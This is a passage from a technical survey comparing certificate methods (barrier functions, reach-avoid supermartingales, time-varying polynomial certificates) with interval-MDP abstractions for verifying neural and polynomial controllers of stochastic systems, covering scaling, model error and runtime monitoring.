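where x′ is the next state. The probability of staying safe for H steps is 1 − F(H, x). On a continuous state space nobody can carry out this recursion exactly, so each method replaces F by a larger function that is easier to handle.

The barrier method simplifies the recursion by replacing the starting function F(0, x) with a nonnegative function B that is at least 1 on U. It also replaces all the later averages with a single number β, chosen so that E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + β at every safe state. By induction, F(k, x) is at most B(x) + kβ. If B is at most η on the initial states, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least 1 − η − βH, which is the bound Mathiesen and colleagues use.

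A finite model keeps the recursion but rounds up within each region s:

G(k, s) = max Σ T(r | x)·G(k−1, r)

The maximum is over the states x in s, the sum is over the regions r, and T(r | x) is the probability of moving from x to r. An interval MDP can raise the bound further, because it maximizes over every distribution that fits the intervals, including distributions that no state in s has.

The finite model rounds separately for each region and each step, whereas β is one number for all safe states and all steps. β must therefore be large enough for the worst safe state, and the barrier function's bound includes that value at every step, even if the system is rarely in that state.

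### A random walk with a known answer

Laurenti and Lahijanian tested both methods on a simple system, x(t+1) = x(t) + ω(t), where the noise ω(t) is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. The state starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps.

| Method | Proven probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Barrier equal to 1 on U and 0 elsewhere | 0 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.001 |
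| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.828 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 16 | 0.839 |
| Neural barrier, two layers of 32 neurons | 0.802 |
| Interval model, 20 cells | 0.751 |
| Interval model, 100 cells | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.988 |

The barrier in the first row is the exact F(0, x), but it gives no useful bound. From a state just inside the border, the next state is unsafe with probability almost 1/2, so β is about 1/2 and βH is about 5.

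Raising the degree from 4 to 16 hardly helps, because the same limit applies to every barrier function. Under any rule for stopping a run early, the expected value of B rises by at most β per step, and B is at least 1 if the run has failed. The probability that the run has failed when it stops is therefore at most η plus β times the mean number of steps. Suppose a run starts at 0.25 and stops when the state becomes unsafe or falls below about 0.18. It lasts ten steps on average and fails with a probability of about 13%. Every barrier function must then have η + 10β ≥ 0.13, so no polynomial or network of any size can prove a probability above about 0.87 in this way. The limit arises because η + 10β has to cover runs that last ten steps on average as well as runs of exactly ten steps, and the former can go on for much longer when they are close to failing.

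The interval model has no such limit, but with 20 cells it gives a looser bound than a polynomial of degree 4. The paper doesn't report computing times, so it's unclear how much longer the tighter bounds take to compute.

### Does the error of a finite model grow with time?

A convergence proof by Laurenti and Lahijanian gives some theoretical support for the claim by Žikelić and colleagues. It shows that each step adds at most Lδ to the error of an interval model, where δ is the cell width and L is a Lipschitz constant for the transition probabilities. The error after H steps is therefore at most HLδ. Keeping this bound below a fixed limit requires cells half as wide when the task is twice as long.

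But HLδ is a worst-case bound, which Laurenti and Lahijanian describe as generally conservative. In the random walk, H = 10 and L is about 4, so for 100 cells of width δ = 0.02 the formula allows an error of 10 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.8, whereas the actual error was 0.013. Users don't need the formula, since the model gives lower and upper bounds directly.

The error can shrink as the time limit gets longer. In the six-state system with a probability of moving up between 0.30 and 0.36, the probability of arriving is between 0.64 and 0.70 within one step, between 0.855 and 0.909 within five steps, and between 0.954 and 0.980 without a deadline. The gap shrinks from 0.06 to less than 0.03 because most runs end early, and an error in the transition probabilities can't affect a run that has already ended.

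Plain Markov chains take the transition probabilities from one representative state in each region, so they need a separate estimate of the error this causes. According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, this error generally grows linearly with time, as it does for barrier functions, and the resulting bounds are usually looser than those of interval models. In the six-state system, using 0.33 everywhere gives a probability of 0.884 for five steps. Each transition probability could be wrong by 0.03, so the simplest error estimate is five times that, or 0.15. This leaves a guarantee of 0.734, compared with 0.855 from the intervals. After 34 steps the estimated error exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The criticism by Žikelić and colleagues applies to this kind of finite model.

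### Without a deadline

Certificates compare better on tasks without a deadline. A RASM must decrease in expectation, so β is 0 and no error accumulates. Laurenti and Lahijanian exempt this case from their criticism. The plateau in the random walk is therefore little evidence that RASM bounds are loose. They can still be loose for other reasons, such as the drop in the certificate's value as a run approaches the target.

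Interval models also work without a deadline. The convergence theorem covers only safety over a fixed number of steps, but its proof appears to carry over to reaching a target by a deadline. If so, the lower bound without a deadline converges too, because the probability of reaching the target within H steps approaches the probability of ever reaching it as H grows. One can choose a large enough H and then a fine enough grid for that H. In practice this grid may be far too large, and on a coarse grid the lower bound can be 0, as in the halving system.

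| | Deadline of H steps | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One certificate | Loses βH | Loses nothing over time, since β = 0 |
| Plain Markov chain | Error estimate grows with H | No guarantee |
| Interval model | Error at most HLδ, often much smaller | Valid bounds, but possibly useless on a coarse grid |

### Certificates that change over time

With a deadline, a certificate can avoid the constant β by using a different function for each number of remaining steps. Mazouz and colleagues do this for reach-avoid problems. Their function R(x, i) is nonnegative and gives a lower bound on the probability of arriving safely within i steps. In its strictest form, it has to satisfy these conditions:

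- R(x, i) ≤ 1 on the target and R(x, i) ≤ 0 on the unsafe set.
- R(x, 0) ≤ 0 at all other states, because no steps remain.
- R(x, i) ≤ E[ R(x′, i−1) ] at all other states for i ≥ 1.

A polynomial that is 0 on a region is 0 everywhere. Mazouz and colleagues therefore allow the function to exceed each limit by a small amount and subtract these amounts from the final bound. Each step has its own allowance, so one difficult step doesn't increase the amounts subtracted for the others.

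Let R(x, i) be the lower bound that an interval model gives on the probability of arriving within i steps from the region that contains x. R satisfies all three conditions exactly, so apart from its jumps at the borders between regions, it is a time-varying certificate with one adjustable number per region and step. A polynomial or a network has fewer adjustable numbers but can vary within a region.

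Mazouz and colleagues computed polynomial certificates by sum-of-squares optimisation, a convex method that proves a polynomial nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. The table compares the bound from the best single certificate without a deadline with the bound from a time-varying certificate with a deadline. Both are lower bounds on the probability of ever arriving, since every run that arrives by the deadline counts towards that probability.

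| System | Success in simulation | One certificate | Time-varying certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction, 2 dimensions | 0.96 | 0.89 (degree 24, 71 s) | 0.95 (degree 10, 20 steps, 58 s) |
| Aircraft, 3 dimensions | 0.99 | 0.90 (degree 24, 417 s) | 0.99 (degree 6, 30 steps, 1,124 s) |
| Temperature in 2 rooms | 0.85 | 0.58 (degree 12, 589 s) | 0.81 (degree 8, 10 steps, 453 s) |
| Temperature in 3 rooms | 0.82 | 0 (degree 8, 5,289 s) | 0.74 (degree 6, 10 steps, 5,989 s) |

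The time-varying certificates give tighter bounds on all four systems, although their polynomials have lower degrees. On the aircraft, the bound depends strongly on the deadline and is only 0.55 for ten steps. On another benchmark, with 50 steps, a time-varying certificate of degree 6 gave a bound of 0.78, whereas an earlier condition by Xue gave 0.61 even at degree 18.

Mazouz and colleagues also tested the RASM conditions with polynomials instead of a neural network. On the contraction, with the hardest of three initial sets, the RASM gave bounds of 0.24 at degree 14 and 0.34 at degree 20, and the optimisation failed at degree 24. Their own single certificate gave bounds of 0.65, 0.81 and 0.89 in about the same time. R(x) = 1 − (1 − p)·V(x) converts a RASM V into a certificate of their kind, so the difference can't come from the theory alone. A nonnegative polynomial must eventually become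 large far from the region of interest, and Gaussian noise sometimes carries the system there. This raises the expected next value, which makes it harder for V to decrease but easier for R to satisfy its condition.

The same effect also casts some doubt on the bounds. R would have to stay low everywhere outside the safe region and the target, which is impossible for a nonconstant, nonnegative polynomial. The one-dimensional experiments therefore use a bounded unsafe set and leave R unconstrained beyond it. In one of them, the state starts near 1.85, shrinks by a quarter per step and has to land between 0.7 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 9% of runs jump over the target and don't get back within ten steps, but the reported lower bounds for ten steps go up to 0.99. The bounds in the table above, however, don't exceed the simulated success rates.

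The printed conditions for a single certificate also have a gap. They put no limit on R for runs that are still under way, so a system that never moves could get a bound of 1. The bound without a deadline holds if every run is certain to eventually reach the target or leave the safe set. Normally distributed noise in every coordinate ensures this when the safe set is bounded.

Neither of these studies compares a RASM with a finite model on a neural policy. Laurenti and Lahijanian compare barrier functions with finite models on a random walk with no policy. Mazouz and colleagues use linear and polynomial systems, with simple controllers or none, and compare certificates only with each other. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) likewise compares different certificate conditions.

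### Does a good certificate always exist?

A certificate's bound can be loose because no better certificate exists or because the search did not find one. For safety without a deadline, Xue (2024) proved in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* that a barrier function for the threshold p exists if and only if the system stays safe forever with probability at least p. The usual barrier theorem shows that such a function guarantees this probability. Conversely, if the system is that safe, the exact probability of ever leaving the safe set satisfies all the conditions for a barrier function.

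Reach-avoid problems are harder because the certificate must also prove that the system reaches the target. Xue gives one condition for systems that are certain to eventually reach the target or leave the safe set. For other systems, a second condition works if the true probability is strictly above p. Both results are for a single initial state.

A similar argument works for RASMs, if we ignore for the moment that they must be continuous. Like Xue's second condition, it starts from a lower bound on the true probability. Let v(x) be the reach-avoid probability from x, except that a success after t steps counts only γ^t, for some γ just below 1. Then v is 1 on the target, 0 on the unsafe set and equal to γ·E[v(x′)] elsewhere. If the true probability from the initial state x₀ is above p, then v₀ = v(x₀) is also above p when γ is close enough to 1. Define

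V(x) = (1 − v(x)) / (1 − v₀)

V is nonnegative, equals 1 at x₀, and equals 1/(1 − v₀) on the unsafe set, which is more than 1/(1 − p). Outside the target and the unsafe set, its expected value falls by (1/γ − 1)·v(x)/(1 − v₀) per step. Wherever V is below 1/(1 − p), v is above (v₀ − p)/(1 − p), so this decrease is at least some ε > 0. V therefore has all the properties of a RASM except continuity.

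The RASM conditions themselves allow bounds arbitrarily close to the true probability, because some function satisfies them for any threshold strictly below it. There may be no such function for a threshold equal to the true probability, as in the six-state system.

A neural network is continuous, however, and v usually jumps at the borders of the target and the unsafe set. For a related condition, Xue (2026) shows in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* that if the true probability is above the threshold by some margin on the whole initial set, some continuous function satisfies the condition, and so does some polynomial.

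The theorem requires that the next state is unlikely to fall into any set of very small volume, so that smoothing a jump within a thin layer hardly changes the expected values. Uniform noise added to every coordinate meets this requirement, but noise with finitely many outcomes does not. Xue also assumes that one step from the safe set always ends in a bounded region, which excludes additive normal noise. For polynomial systems, a sum-of-squares search eventually finds the function. Networks with ReLU or tanh units aren't polynomials, so this search doesn't apply to a typical neural policy.

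### Two functions instead of one

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, separate the two tasks that a RASM combines. They choose a region I and use one function to bound the probability of ever leaving it. They then use a ranking supermartingale to show that a run that stays in I reaches the target with probability 1.

Their example is a gambler who wins 1 euro with probability 0.51 and loses 1 euro with probability 0.49 in each round. Starting from 10 euros, the gambler eventually goes broke with probability (49/51)^10, or about 0.6703. A ranking supermartingale alone can't prove this, because about a third of all runs never reach 0. Now let I contain all fortunes below a ceiling y, and count a run that reaches y as a failure. The function y − x falls by 0.02 per round on average, so it is a ranking supermartingale within I. The probability of reaching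 y before 0 has an exact formula, which gives these lower bounds on going broke:

| Ceiling y | Proven probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.6702 |

Abate and colleagues prove that a suitable region exists for any desired accuracy, even on a continuous state space, and that the bound can be exact on a finite one. These results guarantee a complete certificate only if the method for proving arrival with probability 1 is complete, and ranking supermartingales are not. For example, with a fair coin, the gambler goes broke with probability 1, but the average number of rounds this takes is infinite, and a ranking supermartingale would imply that it is finite.

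*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) closes this gap for systems with countably many states. It combines the same kind of region with complete methods for proving arrival. The resulting certificates can prove any lower bound strictly below the true probability, and can prove probability 1 when that is the true value. Part of the theory also covers continuous state spaces, but the complete certificates do not.

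### Existence within a network of a given size

None of these theorems gives the network size or polynomial degree that a particular system needs, and the search can miss a suitable network even when one exists. In the random walk, the neural barrier proved a smaller probability than a polynomial of degree 4 did, although the argument above allows bounds up to about 0.87. In the three-room temperature example, a single polynomial of degree 8 proved nothing, while about 82% of simulated runs succeeded.

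A finite model is similarly limited by the number of cells that fit into memory. But a user who wants a tighter bound can refine the grid, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds shows how much they could still improve. A certificate that proves a success probability of at least 90% doesn't show this, since the policy may succeed in 91% of runs or in nearly all of them.

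## Which method copes with more dimensions and longer tasks

The number of regions in a finite model grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Abate writes that certificates have "the potential to mitigate" this growth, but the usual check of a neural RASM also needs a grid of cells.

### Counting the cells

A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10⁴ cells in two dimensions, 10⁶ in three and 10⁸ in four, whether it is used to check a certificate or to build an abstraction. The noise grid also grows, from 144 cells for two components to 20,736 for four, at the 12 intervals per component used in most of the two-dimensional tests by Badings and colleagues. A uniform check in four dimensions would then have to bound the certificate about two trillion times.

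The methods differ mainly in storage. An interval MDP for a fixed policy has a lower and an upper probability for each pair of cells, or 2κ²ⁿ numbers with κ cells per axis and n dimensions. At 8 bytes per number and 100 cells per axis, this takes 1.6 gigabytes in two dimensions and 160,000 terabytes in four. Real programs often need much less because they can leave out most pairs, whose cells are too far apart for a single step.

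The verifier checks a certificate on each cell independently, so it can discard cells that have passed and check different cells in parallel. Splitting a cell affects only that cell, whereas in an abstraction it also changes the transition probabilities of every cell that leads to it.

An abstraction needs no training. Certificates avoid storing a number for each pair of cells, but the number of cells still grows with the number of dimensions. For example, Badings and colleagues could certify their four-dimensional drone in only half of the runs.

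### Storing probabilities by coordinate

*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) reduces the storage that abstractions need by using the fact that noise often acts on each coordinate independently. The probability of moving to a cell is then the product of one probability per coordinate, and the model stores intervals only for these factors. This takes 2nκⁿ⁺¹ numbers instead of 2κ²ⁿ. At 100 cells per axis, the memory drops to 32 megabytes in two dimensions and 640 gigabytes in four.

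The product form also tightens the bounds. Suppose a step goes left or right and, independently, up or down, and the probabilities of going right and of going up are each between 0.4 and 0.6. If the run succeeds from the upper left and lower right cells and fails from the other two, the chance of success is at least 0.48. An ordinary interval MDP built from these bounds includes only a probability range for each cell, from 0.16 to 0.36. Both good cells can then have probability 0.16, which lowers the bound to 0.32, although no pair of independent moves has this distribution.

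Finding the exact worst case of a product is hard in general, so Mathiesen and colleagues minimize over one coordinate at a time. The worst probability of going up may then depend on whether the run went left or right, which gives a bound of 0.40 in the example. They prove that this shortcut never gives a looser bound than the interval MDP built from the same factors.

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani et al., 2026) builds the same kind of model from simulated steps instead of formulas. The table shows the largest cases from both papers. The first three bounds are averages over all starting cells for a ten-step task, and the last is for one starting state.

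| System | Cells | Memory | Memory for all pairs of cells | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 6 dimensions | 262,144 | 0.24 GB | 1,100 GB | 0.958 |
| Linear, 7 dimensions | 2,097,152 | 2.3 GB | 70,400 GB | 0.952 |
| Cart and pole, 4 dimensions | 192,000 | 0.6 GB | 1.6 GB | 0.004 |
| Planar robot, 4 dimensions | 810,000 | 3.4 GB | 80 GB | 0.868 |

Seven dimensions is a large step for abstractions, but this case is easy because the system is linear and has no control input, it only has to stay safe, and the grid has just eight cells per axis. The figures for the two linear systems also assume that the ordinary model stores every pair of cells, including those with probability 0. For the planar robot, both programs leave out such pairs, and the saving is 24-fold rather than the 6,750-fold calculated from the formulas.

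The cart-pole system is more relevant to neural policies, because a neural network describes its dynamics. Its average lower bound is almost 0, and the average gap to the upper bound is 0.76. Storing the probabilities by coordinate evidently does not remove the looseness from bounding a network over a cell.

Computing time also remains a problem. Each round of value iteration still combines every cell with every other, so the time grows with the square of the number of cells. The seven-dimensional system took almost four hours for ten steps, and a hundred steps would take about ten times as long. For the planar robot, Nazeri's method used 25,000 simulated steps for each of nine actions in each cell, or about 180 billion steps in total.

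All of this depends on independent noise. Nazeri and colleagues prove that a model in product form can't soundly represent a system whose transition probabilities don't factorize on the grid, however wide the intervals are. A gust of wind that pushes a drone forwards and upwards together violates this condition. Noisy sensors, as in the tests of Zhi and colleagues, usually violate it too, because a wrong reading changes the action, which affects several coordinates. Mathiesen's method can handle some dependent noise by treating it as a mixture of independent distributions.

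Even with this storage scheme, value iteration keeps one value for every cell. *Unraveling tensor structures in correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2025) and *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) compress these values too. If the value of a cell is a product of one factor per coordinate, four lists of 100 numbers replace 10⁸ values. This suits several robots that move independently and must all succeed, because their success probabilities multiply. More complicated tasks need a combination of many such products, and the number needed is generally hard to predict.

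### Polynomial certificates without a grid

Sum-of-squares optimization can prove a polynomial certificate correct without dividing the state space into cells. The certificate's size depends on its number of coefficients, which for a polynomial of degree 8 is 45 in two variables, 495 in four and 12,870 in eight. A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10¹⁶ cells in eight dimensions. The computation needed for the optimization grows roughly with the cube of the number of coefficients, so eight dimensions still require millions of times more computation than two.

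A time-varying certificate has one polynomial for each number of remaining steps. For a deadline of H steps, solving for all of them in one large program takes about (H + 1)³ times as much computation as solving for one. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) reduces this factor to H + 1. For 20 steps, the factor falls from 9,261 to 21.

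The condition on R(x, i) involves only one other polynomial, R(x, i−1), so the method can compute the polynomials in sequence. It computes those for 0 and 1 remaining steps together, fixes them, computes the one for 2 steps, and continues up to H. Each problem has the same size, so memory use no longer grows with the deadline.

The initial set only appears in the last problem, so the earlier problems contain no direct information about where a high bound will be useful. Minimizing the allowances at each step gives poor results, so Mazouz and colleagues try two other objectives. In the first, they simulate runs from the initial set and maximize R(x, i) at the states those runs reach with i steps left. In the second, they maximize it at points spread evenly over the safe set. Neither objective changes the conditions, so a poor choice of points weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

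Evenly spread points gave better bounds on the reach-avoid tasks. For a three-dimensional aircraft and 20 steps, the sequential method proved a bound of 0.956 with degree 20 in 685 seconds. The single large program reached 0.886 with degree 8 in about the same time and ran out of memory at degree 10. Solving the problems one after another loses some accuracy, but here the higher degrees more than make up for that loss.

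The largest system is a quadrotor model with eight dimensions. The sequential method proved a bound of 0.952 for a given controller and 0.978 when it also computed the controller, while the single program ran out of memory even at degree 2. However, the dynamics are linear, and the task lasts only 0.2 seconds (20 steps of 0.01 seconds). The sequential method also handled a six-dimensional nonlinear system, but that system consists of three separate two-dimensional oscillators.

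Some of the published bounds look too high. They go up to 0.995 for a two-dimensional contraction, but the printed dynamics and noise imply a true reach-avoid probability of at most about 0.92. Two steps after starting from the corner (1.7, −0.1) of the initial set, a run's second coordinate has a mean of about −0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.11. It has about an 8% chance of being below the safe limit of −0.5 while the run is still far from the target. Either the experiment used different settings, or the program again left the polynomials unconstrained outside a bounded unsafe region. The paper gives no simulated success rates for comparison, so the eight-dimensional bounds also need an independent check.

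The certificates and controllers are both polynomials rather than neural networks, and the controllers have degree 2. The dynamics must also be polynomial, and the noise must have a closed-form moment generating function, as the normal distribution does. One could replace a neural policy with polynomial bounds on separate regions, but that would again require dividing the state space.

### Longer tasks in stages

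A RASM sets no time limit for reaching the target, but long tasks make training harder because a single policy and a single certificate must cover the whole task. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) instead divide the task into stages in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*.

One method for longer tasks represents the task as a graph. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to another. The algorithm trains a separate neural policy and RASM for each edge, and the system switches to the next policy when it enters the next region. A RASM's guarantee holds from every state in its initial set, so the stage probabilities can be multiplied regardless of where in the region the previous stage ended. Five stages at 0.99 give 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. To guarantee 0.99 for the whole task, each of the five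 stages would need about 0.998.

If there are several routes, the algorithm keeps the one with the highest product. For each edge, it searches for the highest threshold it can certify. It skips edges that start from a region where the product is already below the required probability, which avoids training policies that could not help.

In the test, an agent had to cross a square of nine rooms, from one corner room to the opposite one, without touching the walls. The original RASM method failed to certify any policy for the whole task. With a limit of four hours per stage, the new method certified policies for nine stages, at probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best route had three stages, certified at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave a guarantee of 33.0% for the whole task.

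This guarantee is weak, probably more because the certificates are loose than because the policies are unsafe, since none of the plotted runs touched a wall. Multiplying the stages' bounds compounds the slack in each one, so better certificates would help a lot. If each stage reached the 99.9999% that Badings and colleagues later proved on other two-dimensional tasks, the bound for three stages would be 99.9997%.

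Dividing a task into stages does not reduce the number of dimensions, since each certificate still has to cover the full state.

### A sharper bound from the same certificate

To reduce the loss in each stage, Žikelić and colleagues also derive a better bound from a RASM. They replace the fixed decrease ε with a factor γ below 1:

E[ V(f(x, π(x), ω)) ] ≤ γ · V(x)

They call a function with this property a multiplicative RASM if it also has a positive minimum outside the target. Every ordinary RASM with decrease ε is a multiplicative RASM with γ = 1 − ε/λ, where λ is its lower bound on the unsafe set, so the improvement needs no new training.

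The better bound comes from dividing V by γᵗ after t steps. The result still never rises in expectation before the run stops. If the system needs at least N steps to reach the unsafe set, this new quantity must reach at least λ/γᴺ there, and Ville's inequality gives

reach-avoid probability ≥ 1 − γᴺ/λ

The original bound was 1 − 1/λ. In the six-state system, V(x) = 1.9^(x−1) has γ ≈ 0.984 and λ ≈ 13.03, and a run needs at least four steps to get from state 1 to state 5. Accounting for those steps raises the bound from 0.923 to 0.928, while the true probability is 0.968.

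The paper computes N as (λ − 1)/(L_V·Δ), rounded down, where Δ is the largest distance the system can move in one step. For γ = 0.99, L_V = 5, Δ = 0.1 and λ = 100, it reports an increase from 99% to 99.87%. But these values are impossible in the nine rooms. The square is 3 wide, so a function with L_V = 5 can vary by at most 30 and can't rise from 1 to 100.

N can't exceed the distance to the unsafe set divided by Δ, whatever λ is. An agent that starts near the middle of a room and moves up to 0.1 per step can hit an adjacent wall after about five steps. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the probability of failure then shrinks by only about 5%. It shrinks more when the unsafe set is many steps away.

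### The limits today

The largest cases so far depend heavily on how regular the system is and on whether it has a neural policy.

| Method | Largest tested case | Neural policies tested | Main condition on the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural certificate on a grid, discrete time | 3 dimensions, or 4 in half of the runs | Yes, trained with the certificate | Known distribution, independent components if unbounded |
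| Neural certificate in continuous time | 5 dimensions for a very regular system, 3 for an aircraft | Yes, up to two layers of 64 units | Continuous paths without jumps |
| Sequence of polynomial certificates | 8 dimensions, linear | No | Moment generating function in closed form |
| Interval MDP stored by coordinate | 7 dimensions, linear, ten steps | No | Independent across coordinates |

Certificates and abstractions are both harder to use with larger policies, because the bounds on the policy's output tend to be looser. Tightening these bounds requires smaller cells, which require the most computation in high dimensions. The experiments in seven and eight dimensions did not have this problem because they did not use a neural policy. For reach-avoid tasks on continuous state spaces, the neural policies in these experiments had reliable certificates only up to three dimensions.

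## What happens when the model of the system is wrong

All the bounds so far apply to a real system only as far as the model of it is accurate.

### What both methods take on trust

Certificates and finite models both rely on the dynamics f and the noise distribution that the user supplies, and neither method checks them. If there is a 1% chance that the estimate of a robot's friction is badly wrong, a proven reach-avoid probability of 99.9999% means little. The user also specifies the initial, target and unsafe sets. If an obstacle is missing from the unsafe set, the proof still succeeds, and the robot may hit the obstacle.

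The checking software has to be right too. The theorems assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) distinguishes rounding when the network runs from rounding in the verifier's calculations. A rounded output changes in small jumps, so the network as executed is not a Lipschitz function, even if it would be in exact arithmetic.

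The order of the calculations also affects the result. On a computer that rounds every result to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that interval arithmetic with a fixed rounding mode can therefore miss the output of a deployed network that adds in a different order.

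Some verifiers guard against rounding errors. The tool in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) rounds every operation in the pessimistic direction, though users can switch this off for speed. The one in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) also accounts for different orders of calculation, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. These works are about neural networks in general, not supermartingales. Giacobbe and colleagues report that they confirmed the certificates for two of their test systems in exact arithmetic.

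### A small error in the six-state system

The tightest of the three certificates for the six-state system, V(x) = (2^x − 1 + 0.1x)/1.1, proved a reach-avoid probability of 0.965 on the assumption that the state moves up with probability 1/3. Suppose the real probability is 0.34. From state 4, the expected next value of V is then

0.66 × 6.64 + 0.34 × 28.64 ≈ 14.12

V(4) is 14, so V rises on average and the proof fails. The certificate's bound of 0.9651 is also false now, because the true reach-avoid probability is slightly lower, at 0.9646.

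When the upward probability is 0.336, V still rises at state 4, but the true reach-avoid probability is 0.9665 and the bound holds. When a condition is violated, the bound can still hold, but it is no longer proven.

The other two certificates tolerate larger errors:

| Certificate | Proven reach-avoid probability | Valid for upward probabilities below |
|---|---|---|
| V(x) = x | 0.800 | 0.5 |
| V(x) = 1.9^(x−1) | 0.923 | 0.345 |
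| V(x) = (2^x − 1 + 0.1x)/1.1 | 0.965 | 0.335 |

In this example, the certificates with tighter bounds tolerate less error in the model. The constant ε is a poor measure of this tolerance. The second certificate has a smaller ε than the third, but its decrease grows with V, so its decrease is larger than the third's at state 4, where the third certificate fails first.

### Reclaiming part of a guarantee

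Sometimes the user knows where the system has changed but not how. Water may have spilled in one room of a warehouse, for instance. *VeRecycle* gives a simple rule for this case. Let m be the lowest value of the certificate V in the changed region. If m is at least 1, the old certificate still proves a reach-avoid probability of

min(p, 1 − 1/m)

The proof treats the changed region like an unsafe set. With p′ as the new threshold, V is at least 1/(1 − p′) throughout the region, so the decrease condition does not apply there. Outside the region, the expected next value of V depends only on the dynamics at the current state, which have not changed. V therefore satisfies all the conditions of a RASM for p′.

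Unless the user knows more about the change, they can't use a higher threshold with the same V, because the system might freeze as soon as it enters the region, and V would then stop decreasing there. If m is below 1, the old certificate gives no guarantee.

Suppose that anything may now happen at state 4 of the six-state system. The tightest certificate has V(4) = 14, so it still proves a reach-avoid probability of at least 1 − 1/14, or about 0.929. In the worst case, every visit to state 4 ends in failure, so the best possible guarantee is 14/15, or about 0.933. If the change is at state 3 instead, the certificate proves 0.849, and if it is at state 1, the certificate proves nothing. The rule doesn't help with the earlier example, where the upward probability rose in every state.

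In the nine-room task from the previous section, one certificate proved that a robot gets from room 4 to room 5 with probability at least 0.88. After an unknown change in room 2, the rule still gave a lower bound of 0.70. The robot's original route to the far corner went through room 2, so the guarantee for that route fell to 0. Another route, built from existing policies, still had a guarantee of about 0.34.

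The only computation needed is a lower bound on V over the changed region, which interval bound propagation provides. In the tests, training and checking a new certificate took 919 seconds on average, about a thousand times as long as computing this bound. Averaged over seven possible locations of the change, the reclaimed guarantee for the whole route was 0.38, compared with 0.20 from searching for new certificates from scratch and 0.42 from retraining from the old ones.

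Retraining helped most when the change was next to the target room, where it gave 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the rule. In these cases, the certificates had low values in rooms that the robot did not need to enter. Training had never needed to raise those values because the rooms were harmless at the time.

### One certificate for a family of models

A user who knows the form of the dynamics but not the exact parameter values can try to cover all plausible values at once. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) adds the unknown parameters u to the state x, so the certificate becomes a function V(x, u). The parameters can start at any value in a given set and do not change during a run. For a fixed policy, V must satisfy the four RASM conditions for every u in the set, with the same ε for all u, but only at states the system can reach.

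No new theorem is necessary, because V is an ordinary RASM for the enlarged system. But each parameter adds a dimension, so checking a neural certificate on a grid would take much more computation.

Treating u as constant during a run can give a tighter bound than using intervals. In the earlier example where the upward probability depended on a fixed position within each region, the unsplit interval model gave a bound of only 0.954. If the position is a parameter, then for any threshold below the true minimum of 0.968, there is a function V(x, u) that proves it. But the proof fails if the parameter changes during the run, as friction does when a floor gets wet.

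Mallik and Žikelić search for polynomials with SMT solvers and use no neural networks. They also let the policy depend on u, which is only useful if someone can measure u in operation. Their experiments all use one random walk on a line:

next state = s + a + u₁ + u₂·ω

The action a is between 0 and 0.6, and ω is uniform between −0.75 and 0.25. The walk starts between 2 and 3, and the goal is to reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. The program divides the range of parameters into boxes and tries to prove for each box either that some policy meets this goal or that every policy stays below 90 with probability at least 0.1. If it can prove neither, it splits the box.

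With the better of two solvers, the program settled 87.5% of the parameter range in 83 seconds for one version of the walk and 177 seconds for another. For a third, it settled 85% in 91 seconds but did not reach 87.5% within the 15-minute limit. These problems are small, with at most 11 unknown coefficients.

One of the printed certificates is also wrong. It is meant to show that every policy stays below 90 with probability at least 0.1 when u₁ is between −0.25 and −0.125 and u₂ is 1. If a policy always chooses a = 0.6, the walk moves up by at least 0.1 per step on average, so V rises instead of falling, and the walk reaches 90 in more than 99% of runs. Either the example differs from the program's input, or some of the boxes in the second group are wrong.

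### Betting against the certificate

Often nobody knows where or how the model is wrong. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore test whether V still decreases as it should on the deployed system. One step isn't enough to tell, because V may rise by chance even if the condition holds. Their monitor is a program that observes one run of the system and collects evidence over many steps by placing bets.

At each step it computes a score

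W = ( V(next state) − V(x) + ε ) / B

where B is large enough that W can't be below −1. If the expected decrease condition holds at x, the expected score is at most 0. The monitor starts with a wealth of M = 1. Before each new observation it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only what it has seen so far, and afterwards it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. It raises an alarm when M reaches 1/δ.

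The bound on false alarms takes two lines. Since λW is at least −1, M is never negative. While the condition holds,

E[ M(n+1) | past ] = M(n) · ( 1 + λ·E[ W | past ] ) ≤ M(n)

so M is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05 the alarm level is 20, and a valid certificate triggers an alarm in at most 5% of runs, however long they last and however the monitor chooses its stakes.

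The bound also covers a system that changes partway through a run. Freezing the wealth just before the first violation gives another nonnegative supermartingale, so the probability of an alarm before that violation is at most δ.

### The robot on the hill

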